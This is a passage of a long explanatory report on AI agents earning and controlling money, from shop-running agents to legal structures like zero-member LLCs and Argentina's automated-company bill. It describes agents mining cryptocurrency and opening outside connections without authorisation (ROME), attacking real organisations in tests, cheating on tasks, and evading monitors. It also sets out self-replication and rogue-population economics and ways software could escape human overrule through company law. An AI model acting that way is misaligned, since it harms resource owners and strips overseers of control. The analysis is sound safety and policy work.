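| **Surplus** | **$6,024** | |

Labour costs 75 times as much as computing here. Opus 5.5 ended with $9,235 and cost $476 to run, so with the same helper it would have a surplus of only $459. Cheaper models would help only a little. Willison (2026) notes in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* that OpenAI's newest top model costs 20% less per token (a short piece of text) than GPT-6 Astra. If it used as many tokens, it would save about $160 of Astra's $810 annual computing cost, enough to pay for roughly five hours of the helper's time.

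Luna's computing bill, by contrast, is larger than the shop's revenue. Luna answers the phone, reviews photos of the shop floor and manages staff, which takes computing that the simulation does not require. The simulation's $104 is therefore probably too low for a real business, and its customers may be too generous.

The $6,024 would not make the agent self-funding either. Besides the running costs in Qu and colleagues' test of self-support, a shop has to pay for insurance, permits, taxes, repairs and perhaps proper rent. It needs savings to get through a bad month, and its investors may want their starting capital back. Someone also has to maintain the software. Much of Claudius's improvement came from people at Anthropic and Andon Labs who rewrote its instructions and built it better tools. An independent agent would have to pay for that work or do it itself.

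An AI agent would also need to be allowed to keep the money. Luna cannot own a shop under American law, although it told Sherwood News that it owned and operated Andon Market, and the shop's website called the business "AI-owned" and carried a message signed "Luna, Owner". Any surplus would belong to the company that holds the lease and the bank account, presumably Andon Labs, which would also owe the remaining rent if the shop closed. Claudius's profits belonged to Anthropic or Andon Labs, depending on what the two had agreed, although its instructions also called it an owner. Vending-Bench produces no real money.

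In Project Deal, the gains and losses went to the employees, whom Anthropic paid with gift cards adjusted for what they had bought and sold. One employee, Mikaela, told her agent to buy a present for itself for under $5. It chose 19 ping-pong balls for $3, and Anthropic keeps them in the office on Claude's behalf. Legally, the balls probably belong to Mikaela, because the money came from her budget, or to Anthropic if she gave them to the company.

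## The ROME incident: why agents might gather resources, and what tests show

Claudius, Luna and the models in Vending-Bench tried to make money because people had told them to, but an agent called ROME seems to have started mining cryptocurrency without being told. Mining means running calculations that help maintain a blockchain, in return for new coins. Anyone who controls powerful processors can earn money this way without a customer, an employer or a bank.

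A team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba built ROME to write software and do other work that takes many steps. They trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. ROME made these attempts in sandboxes, closed-off computing environments meant to contain anything that goes wrong.

### What the firewall caught

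The team's technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes how Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers early one morning. Some of it was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or a break-in, but the alerts recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. When the team compared the alert times with the training records, they saw that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the team found in the logs that the agent had started these actions itself.

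The agent had diverted processors from training to mining, which raised the team's costs. It had also opened a connection to an outside computer, which Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* compares to a hidden backdoor. Neither action was requested in the prompts or needed for the assigned tasks. The team called these events "instrumental side effects" of letting an agent use tools freely during reinforcement learning, and concluded that current models were seriously underdeveloped in safety and controllability.

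The team then created training tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as a coding job that looks easier if the agent alters protected system files, and example solutions that avoid those shortcuts. Axios reported in March 2026 that neither the team nor Alibaba had immediately responded to its questions.

The team's account of the incident omits the amount mined and where the coins went. If the agent created its own wallet in a sandbox that the team later deleted, any coins are lost. If it copied an address from someone else's code, a stranger received them. In either case, the firm that ran the agent and paid for the processors would have a good claim to title to the coins.

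### Other explanations for the mining

The account is only a few paragraphs long and includes no logs, so outsiders cannot rule out that a person was responsible. An employee could have used the agent as cover, or someone could have planted instructions in a file the agent read. Either should have been visible in the logs, and the team would have known what to look for because it plants such instructions in its own safety tests, but it could still have missed something.

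It is also unclear which model did the mining. *Let It Flow* describes the incident in a section on preparing training data, and stronger models, including Claude, had produced some of that data by working through tasks in sandboxes. But the same passage attributes the mining to reinforcement learning, which suggests that ROME did it.

Even if ROME acted alone, nobody has shown why it mined cryptocurrency. Agents try a huge number of actions during reinforcement learning, and mining programs are common in the public code that models learn from, so ROME may have started mining by chance, without any plan for the money. The team's remark that the tasks did not require mining fits this explanation, because coins do not help an agent pass a coding test. A log entry in which the agent stated a use for the money would be much stronger evidence of a plan, but the team has not published one.

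### Instrumental convergence

Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connected ROME to an older warning that powerful AI systems would pursue certain "convergent instrumental goals" whatever their overall mission. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), using the example of a chess-playing robot. He argued that, unless its designers took special care, the robot would resist being switched off, break into other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, because doing so would help it play more and better chess.

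The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in his 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will* and his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Suppose one agent's final goal is to photograph every species of beetle and another's is to cure baldness. Neither agent has money as a final goal, but a million dollars would let the first send out photographers and the second run clinical trials. Each will also fail if someone switches it off halfway or changes its goal. An agent that plans well enough will notice this without being trained to be greedy or defend itself, so it has a reason to get money and computing power, protect them, and keep itself running with its goal intact.

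This is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means. Bostrom's list of such means also includes better technology and greater intelligence. He combined instrumental convergence with a separate claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If both claims are right, people can't assume that a very capable agent will have good goals, or that an agent with a harmless goal will use harmless means.

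The argument is stronger for open-ended goals. An agent that has to photograph one beetle may need 20 dollars and would gain little from more, while an agent that has to maximise the number of photographs could always use more money. An agent that plans well also has a reason not to steal a processor if the theft would probably get it caught and shut down, but that reason weakens as the agent gets better at avoiding detection.

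### Turner's theorem

Alex Turner and colleagues expressed part of this argument mathematically in their 2021 paper *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They modelled an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. A policy is a rule for choosing what to do in each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

Suppose an agent must choose between two offers. If it accepts the first, it gets outcome A permanently. If it accepts the second, it gets 100 dollars, which it can spend on outcome B, C or D, also permanently. Each outcome gives the agent some reward every day, but we do not know how much the agent values any of them, so we give each a random value between 0 and 1.

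The agent should turn down the money only if A is the best of the four outcomes, which happens a quarter of the time. In the other three quarters, the optimal policy is to take the money, because the best outcome can be reached only by taking it. This is true even though nobody gave the agent a preference for money.

Turner and colleagues measure this advantage with a quantity they call POWER, the average reward an agent could get from a state if it acted optimally, taken over many possible reward functions:

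POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the total reward that the best policy collects from state s onwards, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the agent gets whatever it does next. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step. E means the average over reward functions. In the example, the state where the agent has accepted the first offer has a POWER of 1/2, the average value of a single random outcome. The state where it has the 100 dollars has a POWER of 3/4, the average value of the best of three random outcomes.

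The theorem also holds for other reward values. If any four different rewards are assigned to the four outcomes in every possible order, the highest reward falls on B, C or D in 18 of the 24 orders. More generally, if the options behind one choice include a relabelled copy of all the options behind another, the first choice is optimal for at least half of the rearrangements of any reward function. A similar result applies to the states in which an agent could settle in the long run, provided it gives enough weight to distant rewards. Since an agent that has been switched off usually has only one future, most reward functions in these models favour staying on.

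### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem describes optimal policies in environments with certain symmetries, and trained models are not optimal. Training strengthens behaviour that scored well, which may leave a model with a collection of habits rather than a goal of getting reward. Turner later wrote that he sometimes fantasised about retracting the paper, because readers were treating optimal policies as a practical guide to what reinforcement learning produces.

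Counting reward functions is also different from predicting which ones developers will choose. A developer who wants outcome A will pick rewards that favour A, and the agent will then turn down the 100 dollars. In a 2022 follow-up, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result to many non-optimal decision procedures, provided that changing the goal reliably redirects what the system does. The extension partly answers the first objection but not the second, since it still relies on counting possible goals.

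In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to examine Bostrom's list and finds less convergence than Bostrom claimed. He finds that agents with randomly selected desires would be biased towards keeping those desires, leaving less to chance and having more choices later, but finds no general bias towards acquiring resources or staying alive. In practice, money very often does give an agent more choices, though this depends on its situation. Still, Gallow's result is a good reason not to treat everything on the list as equally well supported.

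Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, objects on more basic grounds that humans seek dominance because they evolved as social animals, and that machines have no such history. In a 2019 exchange, the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to survive even without a survival instinct, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. LeCun answered that this reason would disappear once the robot had delivered the coffee, and that only an extremely foolish designer would give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards.

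Russell's reply about instinct seems right. LeCun's point about limited tasks is a good one, but the assumption that designers would avoid open-ended goals now looks wrong. Sigil Wen's Automaton tells agents whose balance is near zero to seek any path to revenue, and Vending-Bench scores agents solely on their bank balance. These agents are far from superintelligent, but people gave them open-ended goals as soon as the technology allowed it.

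### How training could produce the habit

A model could also learn to gather resources without reasoning about its goals. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains that an agent might take extra computing power inside an AI company because training rewards agents for solving problems by whatever means they can find, or at least for convincing the grader that they have. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found in 2026 that agents "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. An agent with this habit might take a processor without permission to finish one job, even if it had no interest in keeping it afterwards.

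Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of the model Claude Mythos Preview, describes two ways training could lead to this kind of behaviour. A badly designed training task might directly reward a model for taking power it should not have. Or tasks might reward acceptable behaviour, such as planning far ahead or acquiring resources with permission, which the model might then carry over to situations where it is harmful.

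To check for both problems, the company gave an early version of Mythos Preview the details of each of its training environments. The model rated each one on whether it rewarded goals that reached far into the real world, and on whether gaining resources or influence would help earn a high score. The check kept failing on 0.3% of the environments, and none of the rest were rated above 18 out of 100. People reviewed the environments where the check failed and all those rated above 5, and found nothing concerning.

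That is useful evidence about the tasks, but a model with hidden aims would be a poor judge of its own training. The company's separate check for faulty environments had also missed some problems. A clean result also depends on the training tasks. A company that trained models to run profitable shops would presumably get higher scores, since the whole task is to acquire resources.

### From RepliBench to real incidents

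An agent's reasons for gathering resources matter less if it can't get any. In 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) introduced RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations of the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet. They cover obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), obtaining computing power, starting a copy and keeping it running. Some tasks involve getting past financial services' identity checks or buying computing time from a cloud provider.

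AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by the summer of 2025. Models did better at the early stages, getting money and computing power, than at starting copies of themselves and keeping them running. At that time AISI had no evidence of a model trying to replicate without being asked.

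An agent that scores 60% on separate tasks may be much less likely to complete them all in sequence. If replication took four steps, each with a 60% chance of success and no second attempts, the agent would complete all four about 13% of the time. Retrying some steps would raise the odds, but each failure might alert somebody. RepliBench also uses simplified versions of real tasks, and AISI thought 2025 models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

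Those models are now well over a year old. Live in the Future reports that in a 2026 test by Palisade Research, Claude Opus 4.6 got a model running on another computer in 81% of attempts. It had to use an openly available model because it had no access to its own weights. The test involved breaking into machines, so it does not show whether an agent could pay for them.

AISI examined more than 1,000 published tools that connect AI systems to financial services and found that new ones increasingly let agents transfer assets or trade instead of only reading data. With such a tool and a willing account holder, an agent can get access to money with much less skill than RepliBench tests for.

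The laboratories' own assessments in 2026 are mixed. In April, Anthropic considered whether Mythos Preview could copy itself to an outside server and then earn or steal enough to pay for computing. It judged that doing this for long without being detected was probably near or beyond the limits of the model's abilities. It thought any attempt would most likely be an extreme workaround during a long and difficult task. It rated the overall risk of serious harm from the model's own misconduct as very low, though higher than for earlier models.

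Later in the year, in the safety documentation for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from very low to low. It attributed the change to uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity tests.

One such incident happened at the UK institute. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a security exercise run 122 times with several models in July 2026, with internet access and some safety filters switched off. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) calls it one of several incidents across the sector in which agents acted in ways their operators had not intended.

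The agents were pursuing an assigned cybersecurity challenge, so the incident is not evidence that they wanted money. But it does make the account of ROME easier to believe, because an agent that goes outside its task to attack a stranger's computer could also do so to use that computer's processors.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in realistic browsing and office tests, GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to take harmful actions such as unauthorised transactions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misconduct. But OpenAI also found Astra harder to monitor, and it sometimes evaded the company's monitors when told to. The lower rate of observed misconduct is therefore encouraging, but less conclusive than it would be for a model that was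 easier to monitor.

### The arithmetic of rogue replication

METR described in 2024 how agents outside anyone's control might grow into a large population. In this scenario, a developer releases a model's weights, a thief steals them, or the model itself copies them out. Agents running on those weights then earn money, for example by fraud, and spend it on computing power to run more agents. METR found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale if the agents were capable enough.

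Qu and colleagues' test of self-support covers a single agent. For a whole population, the price of a new copy and the rate of shutdowns matter too:

daily growth = (income − running cost) ÷ cost of starting a copy − share shut down each day

Suppose each copy needs one rented processor at 2 dollars an hour, or 48 dollars a day, and a new copy costs 240 dollars to set up. (These amounts are invented, as are the incomes and shutdown rates below.)

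| Daily income per copy | Shut down each day | Daily growth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | 3% | +2% | Doubles in 35 days |
| $60 | 6% | −1% | Halves in 69 days |
| $50 | 3% | −2.2% | Halves in about a month |

Small changes determine whether the population grows rapidly or dies out. In the first row, 100 copies would become about 138,000 in a year and would need to bring in more than $8 million a day. Long before that, they would be competing with each other for the same work or victims. A population that large would also attract far more attention from banks, cloud providers and the police. With 3% shut down each day, growth stops when income falls to $55.20 a copy.

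The honest earnings reported so far are far below these amounts. Sami made about 63 cents a day. Claudius and Luna lost money even though they had premises, staff and legal owners who could sign contracts for them, none of which a rogue agent would have. Crime might pay better. Mining cryptocurrency on rented processors usually costs more than the coins are worth, but an agent that mines with stolen computing power, as ROME apparently did, leaves the owner with the bill.

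Better models could change every term in the formula. Agents running on them might earn more per hour, need less computing for the same work and be harder to find. But defenders can use the same models to look for these agents, and the owners of the largest stocks of processors can refuse to rent to unidentified customers.

Even a population of agents that covers its own costs would not necessarily be a catastrophe. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview would have limited potential to do major, irreversible harm from an outside server, compared with what a model might do from inside an AI company that relied on it. A few thousand agents funding themselves through petty fraud would be a serious crime problem, but they would be far more dangerous if they could also improve themselves, attack critical systems or win the support of powerful people.

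### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, published in January 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of wealth without any agent breaking a rule. They point out that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people find them worth repeating. If AI systems increasingly take over these roles, institutions could stop depending on people, and voting and consumer choice might not keep them serving human interests.

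AI systems could gain control of wealth without any change in who owns it. A pension fund with shares in a thousand companies might let an AI system pick its investments because it gets better returns than the human managers did. The companies might put AI systems in charge of hiring, pricing and research for the same reason. The pensioners would still legally own their pensions, the fund would still legally own its shares, and a human board could still dismiss the AI managers. But the board would no longer understand the business well enough to run it any other way, and a fund that went back to human managers would fall behind its competitors.

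The same pressures could spread from one institution to another. If wages shrink and a government gets most of its revenue from taxes on highly automated companies, it has less reason to listen to citizens and more reason to listen to those companies, which can then lobby for rules that favor automation. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that are funded by oil revenue and can neglect their people.

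Norway is a counterexample among oil states. It collects enormous oil revenues and is still a democracy, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil. People who own shares, vote and have honest AI advisers might likewise notice what was happening and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that advice does not remove competition, because each fund might prefer that everyone kept human managers but still be unwilling to be the first to commit to that. How serious the problem is depends largely on whether governments could enforce a common rule, including across borders, before they too depended on the systems they were trying to limit.

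This argument does not depend on instrumental convergence. Better alignment of individual models might not prevent the outcome, because each system could be doing exactly what its owner asked. Freezing a wallet or switching off a server would not help either. The pension fund's AI manager has stolen nothing, and a court would find that the pensioners' fund owns the assets.

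## The zero-member company: putting software in charge under existing law

A pension fund's human board can still dismiss the fund's AI manager, even if doing so would be expensive. American law may already allow companies in which nobody can dismiss the program in charge, because the last owner has left and the company's rules tell it to do whatever the program decides. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern described a way to set one up in 2014, but other lawyers dispute that it would work.

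### A program as trustee

In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, Solum (1992) asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee. A trustee holds title to property but has to manage it for someone else, such as a child who has inherited money.

Solum imagined the change happening in stages. At first, a program picks shares, pays the beneficiaries and files the tax return, and a human trustee checks its work. Later, people who set up trusts tell the trustee to follow the program's investment advice, because trusts do worse when the human overrides it. One trustee can then handle thousands of trusts, mostly by signing what the program has prepared. Finally, someone who wants to avoid paying a trustee's fee, or who worries that a human might steal the money, names the program as trustee.

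American trust law let companies serve as trustees, so a trustee did not have to be human. Solum did not think this settled whether an AI could be one, because companies have human directors. The responsibility objection, as he called it, was that a trustee who invests carelessly must repay the loss, but a program has no money of its own and cannot be punished. The judgment objection was that a trustee may have to make decisions that no AI could make.

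Insurance could deal with much of the responsibility objection, because the beneficiaries mainly want their money back. The judgment objection has weakened since 1992, at least for the simple trusts Solum had in mind, which hold only publicly traded investments and pay out under fixed instructions. The remaining obstacle is that a program that is not a legal person cannot hold title to the trust's assets.

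### How the last member leaves

Bayern's solution is to let a company hold title and put the program in charge of it. He uses a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners are called members and whose internal rules come largely from a private operating agreement. A corporation would suit this less well because American corporate law generally requires directors to be human. Rhee (2024), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, argues that the law could one day let an AI be a director.

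Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, gives the example of software that runs a network of vending machines and pays people in bitcoin to fill them. Suppose that a founder called Rosa wants to make this business independent:

1. She registers an LLC with herself as the only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever the program decides.
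3. She transfers the machines, the software and 10,000 dollars to the company.
4. She resigns as a member, and nobody replaces her.

If this works, the company owns the machines and the money, and it is a party to the contracts the program makes. The program owns nothing, but no human inside the company can overrule it. As with any other LLC, creditors can normally claim only what the company owns. Rosa could still be liable if she carelessly released a dangerous program, because limited liability does not protect people from claims over their own wrongdoing.

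This would solve the problem of the freelance illustrator whose client turns out to be ownerless software. She would have a contract with a company and could sue it. The program would need to detect the lawsuit and hire a lawyer, or the company would lose by default. Bayern suggests the founder could put a lawyer on retainer before leaving.

### Ninety days without a member

The fourth step is the controversial one. Several states have adopted a model statute, the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, under which an LLC dissolves after "90 consecutive days during which the company has no members". Such a gap can arise innocently, for instance when the last parent in a family company dies a few weeks before the children join.

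Bayern answers that Rosa's operating agreement can lengthen the 90 days or remove the limit. The model act's list of rules that an agreement may not change includes a court's power to dissolve a company in certain circumstances, but not the 90-day rule. The official comment on the 2013 version also describes the dissolution rules as defaults, apart from those on dissolution by a court or the state.

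New York allows 180 days "or such other period" as the operating agreement provides. After that, Bayern wrote in a post for the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2019), software can govern the company "without interference from pesky humans". But the period is meant to give the last member's legal representative time to continue the company by joining it or naming someone who will. An agreement that set the period at 500 years would hold the company open for someone nobody expected to join, and a court could reasonably doubt that the legislature meant to allow that.

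In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, Scherer (2018) argues that the device fails under both statutes. New York defines an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons", so he thinks a company stops being an LLC when its last member leaves. He also sees support for his argument in the statute's reference to a manager as "him or her".

Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, replies that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same statute provides for a period with no members. Virginia and the model act also let people create an LLC before it has any members, so that it can be kept for later use. Companies have managed other companies in New York for decades despite the pronouns.

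Bayern has the better reading of the model act. Its drafters separated the rules that parties can change from those they cannot, and they put the 90-day rule among those that can be changed. Bayern's case under New York law is weaker. Scherer's most serious point is mainly about the purpose of the statutes. Legislators who let a company survive a gap between owners did not necessarily agree to companies that never have owners again, and judges sometimes refuse to apply a statute literally when the result seems absurd.

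Bayern doubts that judges would see a reason to refuse. He imagines a robot whose LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours find out and sue. It is hard to say what wrong they have suffered, or who should get the house if the company no longer exists.

Rosa's heirs would be more plausible challengers. Under the model act, a member who leaves normally keeps the right to receive any money the company pays out to its owners. Unless Rosa gave up that right, her heirs could argue that the company dissolved after 90 days and that whatever remains after it pays its debts belongs to them. A dissolved company can still sue and be sued while it sells its property and pays its creditors, which can take years, but it has lost the right to carry on business indefinitely.

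The device's legal status is also uncertain in practice. PBS's *Could an artificial intelligence be considered a person* says the device would give AI systems rights only if courts upheld it, and AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* suggests that someone might soon try to set up a corporation run by an AI. Someone could already have done so unnoticed, because operating agreements are private.

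### Companies that own each other

Rosa can avoid the argument about 90 days by creating two LLCs, each controlled by her program. She makes each company a member of the other, then resigns from both, leaving each with the other as its only member. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, doubts that the statutes permit permanent zero-member LLCs but accepts that this pair, which he calls a "dyad", could work. American corporations generally cannot vote shares in themselves that they hold through a company they control, but LLC statutes typically have no such ban.

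The founder could also keep human members but make them powerless. Bayern describes an LLC with 1,000 members, chosen largely at random and each paid a small sum to join. Any new decision needs 990 votes, and 20 members have agreed in advance to vote no. Since at most 980 can vote yes, the program stays in charge. A member could ask a court to break the deadlock by dissolving the company, but courts rarely grant such requests.

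These variants make the dispute over zero-member companies less important. Even if a legislature required every LLC to have a member, Rosa would still have two ways around the rule. To close them, the legislature would have to require a human with real power to overrule the software, which is much harder to check than whether a name appears on a form.

### Why LoPucki expected no remedy

LoPucki thinks such companies would make AI considerably more dangerous. A company gives software an identity that it can use to hire people, rent premises and hold property without revealing that it is software. He expects these companies to do best at crime, since a program has no body to imprison and no fear of punishment. He mentions a suggestion from bitcoin circles that software could act as a broker for assassins.

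A company may be more useful to an honest agent than to a criminal one, though, because its main legal advantage is that courts will enforce its contracts. An assassination broker could not ask a court to do that. LoPucki's concern about concealment is more persuasive, since criminals do use shell companies to hide money.

LoPucki also argues that competition between governments would prevent a remedy. A business can form its company in one state, operate in the other 49, and remain under the first state's rules on internal management. States earn fees from forming companies, and in 2005 those fees brought in more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue. If Delaware banned software-controlled companies, their creators could go to another state or country. He expects a race to "no meaningful regulation at all" and concludes that governments would have to stop competing for company registrations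 altogether.

The theory fits rules that ordinary businesses dislike and would move to avoid. It fits this case less well. Hardly any of Delaware's paying customers want a company with no owners, so a state could ban such companies and lose very little money. The harder problem is that these companies would remain available if even one state declined to ban them. Congress could set a rule for the whole country, but it would not bind foreign governments.

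### Naming the people behind a company

LoPucki's other worry was that governments did not know who controlled the companies they created. When he wrote, Congress had been considering a disclosure law for nine years. He reported that it had little chance of passing, but Congress passed one in January 2021.

From 2024, the Corporate Transparency Act required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury. These were people who owned at least 25% of the company or had substantial control over it, even if someone else's name was on the public record. The company had to give each one's name, date of birth, address and identity document. Rosa's company would have had no owner to report, and the Treasury expected every company to have at least one human in control, so a truthful report would have exposed the arrangement.

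In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so the duty applies only to foreign companies that register to do business there. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, lists the Act among the measures that have partly addressed LoPucki's concerns. This overstates the Act's effect, because the exemption covers the kind of company Bayern described.

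European rules require more. EU countries keep registers of beneficial owners, and a company that can identify none has to name its senior managers instead. The EU's top court struck down general public access to these registers in 2022 on privacy grounds, but a 2024 directive lets people with a legitimate interest see them, such as journalists investigating money laundering. In the UK, a company may truthfully report that nobody has significant control over it, but at least one director must be human. The UK has been phasing in identity checks for directors since November 2025.

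Disclosure rules depend on people answering truthfully. Bayern points out that someone could register an LLC and invent a member. A real person could also lend their name for a fee and never look at the accounts. American banks still ask a company for the name of a person who manages it, so forming a company might be easier for Rosa's program than opening a bank account for one. The program could hire a manager to satisfy the bank, but that manager could then take the money.

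### States that courted DAOs

Several governments now explicitly allow software in management under their company law. Most of these laws are for blockchain-based groups called decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). Reyes (2021), in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*, notes that several American states have changed their law to accommodate businesses operated entirely through code.

Wyoming's 2021 law let a DAO register as an LLC and choose to be "algorithmically managed", meaning managed by a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. But the DAO had to have at least one member, so Rosa's company would have to keep one to qualify. People also had to be able to update the program. By default, a DAO would dissolve if it approved no proposals and took no action for a year.

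The law was unpopular with some of the people it was meant to attract. In *Wyoming's Legal DAO-saster*, metalex urged legislators to reject the bill, arguing that it rested on "fundamental misunderstandings" of how company law and contract law fit together. One of the lawyers who wrote the piece had helped found a DAO that used an ordinary Delaware LLC. When Wyoming considered requiring DAOs to describe their algorithmic management in plain English instead of ticking a box, LexDAO (2022) objected that a DAO inside a traditional LLC did not have to do this.

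Tennessee and Utah followed Wyoming. Tennessee also requires that people be able to amend the smart contract, according to the National Law Review. Utah created a "limited liability DAO" in March 2023. Norton Rose Fulbright (2023) questioned at the time whether its members could stay anonymous under the new federal disclosure law, but the 2025 exemption has largely removed that conflict. The Marshall Islands, a Pacific country, passed a law in 2022 that lets DAOs from around the world register there as LLCs.

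This looks like the competition LoPucki predicted, with small jurisdictions offering new products to attract fees, but the results are more mixed than he expected. Wyoming and Tennessee both required that people be able to change the code, which is stricter than their general LLC law. That requirement achieves little while the ordinary LLC remains available, because anyone who wants software to make the final decisions has good reason to use an ordinary LLC instead.

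### Sarcuni v. bZx

DAO members want a legal form because operating without one can be expensive. bZx, a cryptocurrency lending and trading service, was run by a DAO whose token holders could vote on its decisions. In November 2021, a hacker tricked one of its developers into opening a malicious file and stole about $55 million. Users who had lost money sued the DAO and people and companies connected with it.

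In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), a federal court in California held that the users had plausibly argued that the DAO was a general partnership. American law can treat people who run a business together for profit as partners even if they never signed anything, and each partner is personally liable for the partnership's debts. A token holder with 500 dollars at stake could in theory owe millions. The judge decided only that the case could continue, not that any particular token holder had to pay. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has cited the ruling as a reason to create a new kind of company for AI, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*.

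Ooki, the DAO that took over bZx's business, lost a separate case that June. The federal derivatives regulator had sued it for running an illegal trading platform. Nobody appeared in court to defend it, and the judge ordered it to pay about $644,000 and shut down its website. An autonomous program could lose the same way if it failed to respond to a lawsuit.

*Sarcuni* would help the creditors of an agent with several human backers who share its profits and decisions, but not the creditors of an agent with no human backers, because a partnership needs at least two persons. Bayern has since argued that judges could recognise new kinds of implied organisation for blockchains, case by case, without forcing them into the partnership rules.

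### A human-controlled holding company

Brensing, an independent researcher, proposes keeping people in the structure. An AI system would run an operating company with a fixed purpose, and a holding company under human control would sit above it. The humans could inspect what the AI does and revoke its authority. Brensing presents this as a middle way between Bayern's zero-member company and LoPucki's call for restrictions, and says a pilot using limited companies in the EU is under development.

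Much of this is already possible, because a parent company can own a subsidiary and let software make most of the subsidiary's decisions. How much would be legally new depends on the country. A German limited company, for example, must have a human managing director, who would owe legal duties to the company and could refuse to carry out the AI's decisions. A pilot there would therefore test whether people will defer to an AI manager more than whether the law will recognise one.

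Brensing also promises "ultimate human liability" through the holding company, but how much a victim could collect depends on the holding company's assets and whether it has guaranteed the AI company's debts. Suppose the AI company has 20,000 euros, the holding company has another 50,000, and the AI causes 200,000 euros in damage. If the holding company merely owns the shares, the victim can normally collect 20,000. If it has guaranteed the AI company's debts, the victim can collect 70,000. The people who control the holding company would owe the other 130,000 only if they had given a personal guarantee or done something wrong themselves.

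## Argentina's bill for companies run by AI

Argentina's government wants to change company law for AI, whereas Bayern and Brensing both had to fit software into laws written for people. On 29 May 2026 the government sent Congress a bill to replace the 1972 General Companies Law and provide for companies that need no employees because software does the work. President Javier Milei promoted the idea in a Financial Times article in June. Although the bill does involve humans, he calls these businesses "non-human corporations", according to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework*.

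### The automated company and the DAO

Most of the bill concerns ordinary businesses. Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a law firm's summary, describes a general shift towards letting owners write their own rules. A company of any type could have a single owner, which could itself be a single-owner company. If the founders did not specify a purpose, the company could do anything lawful. Public registries could not add their own restrictions.

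An "automated company" would do business through AI agents or other autonomous systems and would not need employees. It would have to include the word "Automated" in its name, so suppliers would at least know what kind of company it was before giving it credit. As in Bayern's LLC, the company, not the software, would own the assets.

The bill has more detailed rules for DAOs, which would get their own company type. Suppose Rosa, the founder with the vending machines, wants to run them through a DAO. She signs the founding document as its promoter, so her name is on record. If she orders 3,000 dollars' worth of machines for the company before it is registered, both she and the company are liable for the debt. Once it is registered, only the company is liable. Investors hold tokens, and the program has to block transfers to anyone the company has not identified. Only humans can sit on the management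 body, and the company must register their appointments and departures. When a transaction needs a person's signature, a human representative signs.

After registration, the company's assets back its debts, including compensation for damage its program causes. A manager is personally liable only for deliberate wrongdoing, abuse of power, or breaking the law, the company's rules or its instructions. If the company must register with Argentina's anti-money-laundering agency, one of its representatives must serve as compliance officer. This would probably apply to many DAOs, since the requirement is aimed especially at cryptocurrency businesses.

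Regulators could ask the company how its technology works, but they would need a court order to see any part of the program protected as intellectual property or a trade secret. In a company run by AI, the protected part might well be the part that makes the decisions.

The bill also lists technical reasons for dissolving a DAO, such as its members permanently losing access to the program through no fault of their own. Dissolution would not recover any coins whose only key was lost with that access.

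### Are human shareholders optional?

Milei's government has described a company run by AI agents or robots that signs contracts and holds assets, with or without human shareholders. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) compares this description with legal analyses of the draft and finds that the bill relies on people more than the president suggests. The DAO would have a promoter, a representative and a compliance officer, and a director who configures or supervises an AI system would remain answerable for what it does.

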